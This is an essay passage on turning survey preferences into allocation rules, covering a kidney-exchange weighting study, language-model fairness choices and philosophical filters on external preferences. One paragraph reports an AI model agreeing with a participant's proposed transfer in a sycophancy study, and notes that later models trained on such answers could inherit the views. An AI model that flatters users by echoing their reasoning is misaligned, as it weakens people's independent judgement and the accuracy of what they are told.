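Unlike the voters in the investment game, who had money at stake, the people surveyed in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) had nothing to gain. In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors trade donors, and an algorithm decides the matches.

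The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age had the most support, with 80 people for and 10 against, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use was second (53 for, 5 against), and general health was third (44 for, 9 against). Another 289 people then chose between imaginary patients who differed in all three respects. Each patient was 30 or 70, drank one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or was otherwise healthy.

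| Patient | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% |
| 30, light drinker, cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | about 63% |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 43.5% |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 36.3% |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 6.4% |

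At both ages, respondents favoured a light drinker who had had cancer over a heavy drinker who hadn't. That looks like holding people responsible for their choices but not for their bad luck. But respondents may have thought that heavy drinkers would damage the new kidney or die sooner, and a welfarist would care about that too. Skin cancer in remission may also have seemed minor. Telling respondents that both patients would gain the same number of healthy years would help separate blame from prognosis.

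Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices to get a weight for each kind of patient, and they used these weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the solution with the highest total weight among those that match that many. Suppose two patients could each swap donors with the same third patient, so that only one of the two can get a kidney. If the two differ only in how much they drank, the light drinker gets it. But if the algorithm can save either two heavy drinkers or one light drinker, it saves the two. The researchers thought it would be wrong to use the weights in such cases, since they hadn't asked anyone to compare different numbers of patients.

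Breaking ties still had a large effect. In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange matched about 61.7% of pairs with or without the weights. Every kind of patient had about the same chance of a match without the weights, but with them the exchange matched the most favoured kind nearly twice as often as the least favoured. The weights mainly affected pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. The sizes of the weights hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with numbers between 0.993 and 1 in the same order, the results were almost the same.

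Two matches that produce the same number of transplants can also differ in utility, and weak Pareto lets effort decide only when utility is tied. A 30-year-old will usually gain more years from a kidney than a 70-year-old, so a welfarist wouldn't consider the two matches equally good. But if the light drinker and the heavy drinker would gain equally, using their drinking to choose between them gives weight only to responsibility.

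Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using these weights in a real exchange. They recruited respondents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace, and think doctors, patients and donors should be involved in setting real weights. Their first survey still suggests that it's useful, as a safeguard, to ask people which attributes a system may consider before asking how much each should count. Most respondents didn't find race acceptable, so the second survey left it out, and the model couldn't learn a direct preference about it.

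### Asking a language model instead

A developer could also ask a language model how to divide things, hoping that it has absorbed people's views on fairness. But Hosseini and Khanna found that the models they tested mostly chose efficient allocations, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when this made payoffs very unequal. Human respondents did so less often. The models also rarely chose equal payoffs, which in all but one of the problems would have required giving up efficiency.

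We can't infer from this tendency how a model would treat effort, because every way of dividing $6 between two workers is equally efficient. One could test for this by giving the model the spectator's choice twice, changing only whether performance or a coin toss had picked the winner.

Models can also help form people's judgements. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a participant is deciding how much of a contest winner's $3 to give the loser, knowing there is a 25% chance that luck decided the contest. The participant suggests $0.50 because the winner showed more effort and skill. The AI replies that this sounds consistent with the participant's reasoning.

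If luck here means a coin toss, there is an 87.5% chance that the winner performed better. Under the formula for an uncertain spectator, someone who thinks the worse performer should get nothing would transfer 12.5% of the money, or about $0.38. Someone who thinks the worse performer should get about 6% would transfer $0.50. So the answer is close to a strict meritocrat's, and the AI's approval was reasonable. The participant was already leaning towards a small transfer, and we can't tell from one conversation whether the AI changed anything. But if a developer trains the next model on such answers, it may learn some views that an earlier model encouraged.

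### Preferences about other people's shares

A developer could exclude effort by counting only what people want for themselves. That would leave nothing to count in the kidney study, since none of the 289 respondents was waiting for a kidney, and it would also exclude the views of the 100 spectators. The two workers would remain, one wanting to keep the $6 and the other wanting half of it, and the developer would have to choose between them with a rule that nobody had voted for. Counting only what people want for themselves may be a sensible way to measure welfare, but it overrides what people said when the developer asked them what would be fair.

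Dworkin gave the best-known argument for such a filter. In the 1970s he argued that counting external preferences, which are about what other people should get, gives some people more than their share of influence. In one of his examples, people who don't swim want the town to build a swimming pool instead of a theatre because they admire athletes. If there are 40 swimmers, 50 theatre-goers and 20 admirers, the pool wins by 60 to 50, although more people would use the theatre. Dworkin called this double counting, because each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as his own. He was most concerned about external preferences that come from prejudice, where people want others to get less because they look down on them.

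The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody has been counted twice. Each admirer has one vote and has used it to support the pool, so ignoring that vote would mean not counting the admirer at all. Hart seems right if the town is holding a vote. But if the totals are meant to measure how much good each building would do, they shouldn't include the admirers, because the pool won't make their lives much better. Whether to count an external preference therefore depends on what the developer uses the total for.

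Harsanyi proposed a narrower filter that excludes clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians help others out of goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't require helping him to hurt another. If Mira and Paul hate each other so much that each would accept a utility of 4 instead of 5 if the other also dropped to 4, an aggregator that counted these preferences would have to make both worse off. Harsanyi's filter prevents this, but it violates weak Pareto as applied to the preferences they actually have.

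Dworkin's and Harsanyi's filters treat preferences about desert differently. If a colleague says "Mira should get more because she worked," Dworkin's filter removes that preference because it concerns someone else's share, but Harsanyi's keeps it because it isn't malicious. A developer who wants to exclude spite but keep views about fairness should prefer Harsanyi's.

But applying Harsanyi's filter requires knowing people's motives. A colleague who wants Paul to get nothing may think he didn't earn a share, or may resent him. The two motives can produce the same ranking. One way to tell them apart is to change the facts, as the spectator experiments do. If the colleague would still want Paul to get nothing even if Paul had done all the work, desert isn't the reason. If the colleague relents after hearing about Paul's sick father, circumstance is part of the reason.

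This test detects spite towards a particular person but not prejudice against a group, because someone who wants women to be paid less might apply that view consistently to any woman. As with joint anonymity, excluding this prejudice takes a separate judgement that sex is a bad reason for treating people differently. Dworkin doubted that a democracy could separate personal from external preferences when counting votes, and he proposed protecting people with rights that a majority can't override. A developer can similarly forbid certain outcomes whatever the annotators say, without working out their reasons.

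### Evidence about what matters

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question an assumption behind both filters, that the remaining preferences should decide what a system does. They treat the preferences developers collect as information about what people care about, and distinguish the rule for combining answers from the standard the result should meet.

In their example, a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up those answers is reasonable if the aim is to increase users' immediate welfare. But the answers leave out the people who own the stories, so they are not enough if the aim is to do what is right overall. In that case, it might be better to give copyright holders a veto, even though most users would vote against it. One possible justification is that people who respect one another have to take claims of ownership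 seriously. Another is that everyone might accept such a policy after thinking through its benefits and drawbacks.

On this view, the kidney survey provides evidence, which could be misleading, about what respondents believe and value, but it doesn't establish that light drinkers should come first. If respondents would stop favouring light drinkers on learning that both patients would benefit equally, their answers were evidence of a belief about medicine, which a developer should check with a doctor. Otherwise, the answers are evidence that many people hold patients responsible for drinking, and someone still has to decide whether they are right to do so.

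A welfarist can accept all of this. She already treats choices as evidence of how well off people are, and she can treat respondents' views about drinking as evidence of prognosis alone. Someone who believes in desert can treat the same views as evidence of what patients deserve. So the argument gives both a reason not to follow survey answers mechanically, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about effort.

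Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would settle such disagreements by having the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, according to its role. They think it is easier to agree on standards than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. Where agreement fails, people can often use separate systems that follow different standards. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when a system's decisions leave others much worse off, as a kidney exchange's do. The two patients who could each swap with the same third patient can't use separate exchanges, because only one of them can receive the kidney from the third patient's donor. If the negotiators disagree about whether to consider patients' drinking, they will need some way to combine their views, such as a vote.
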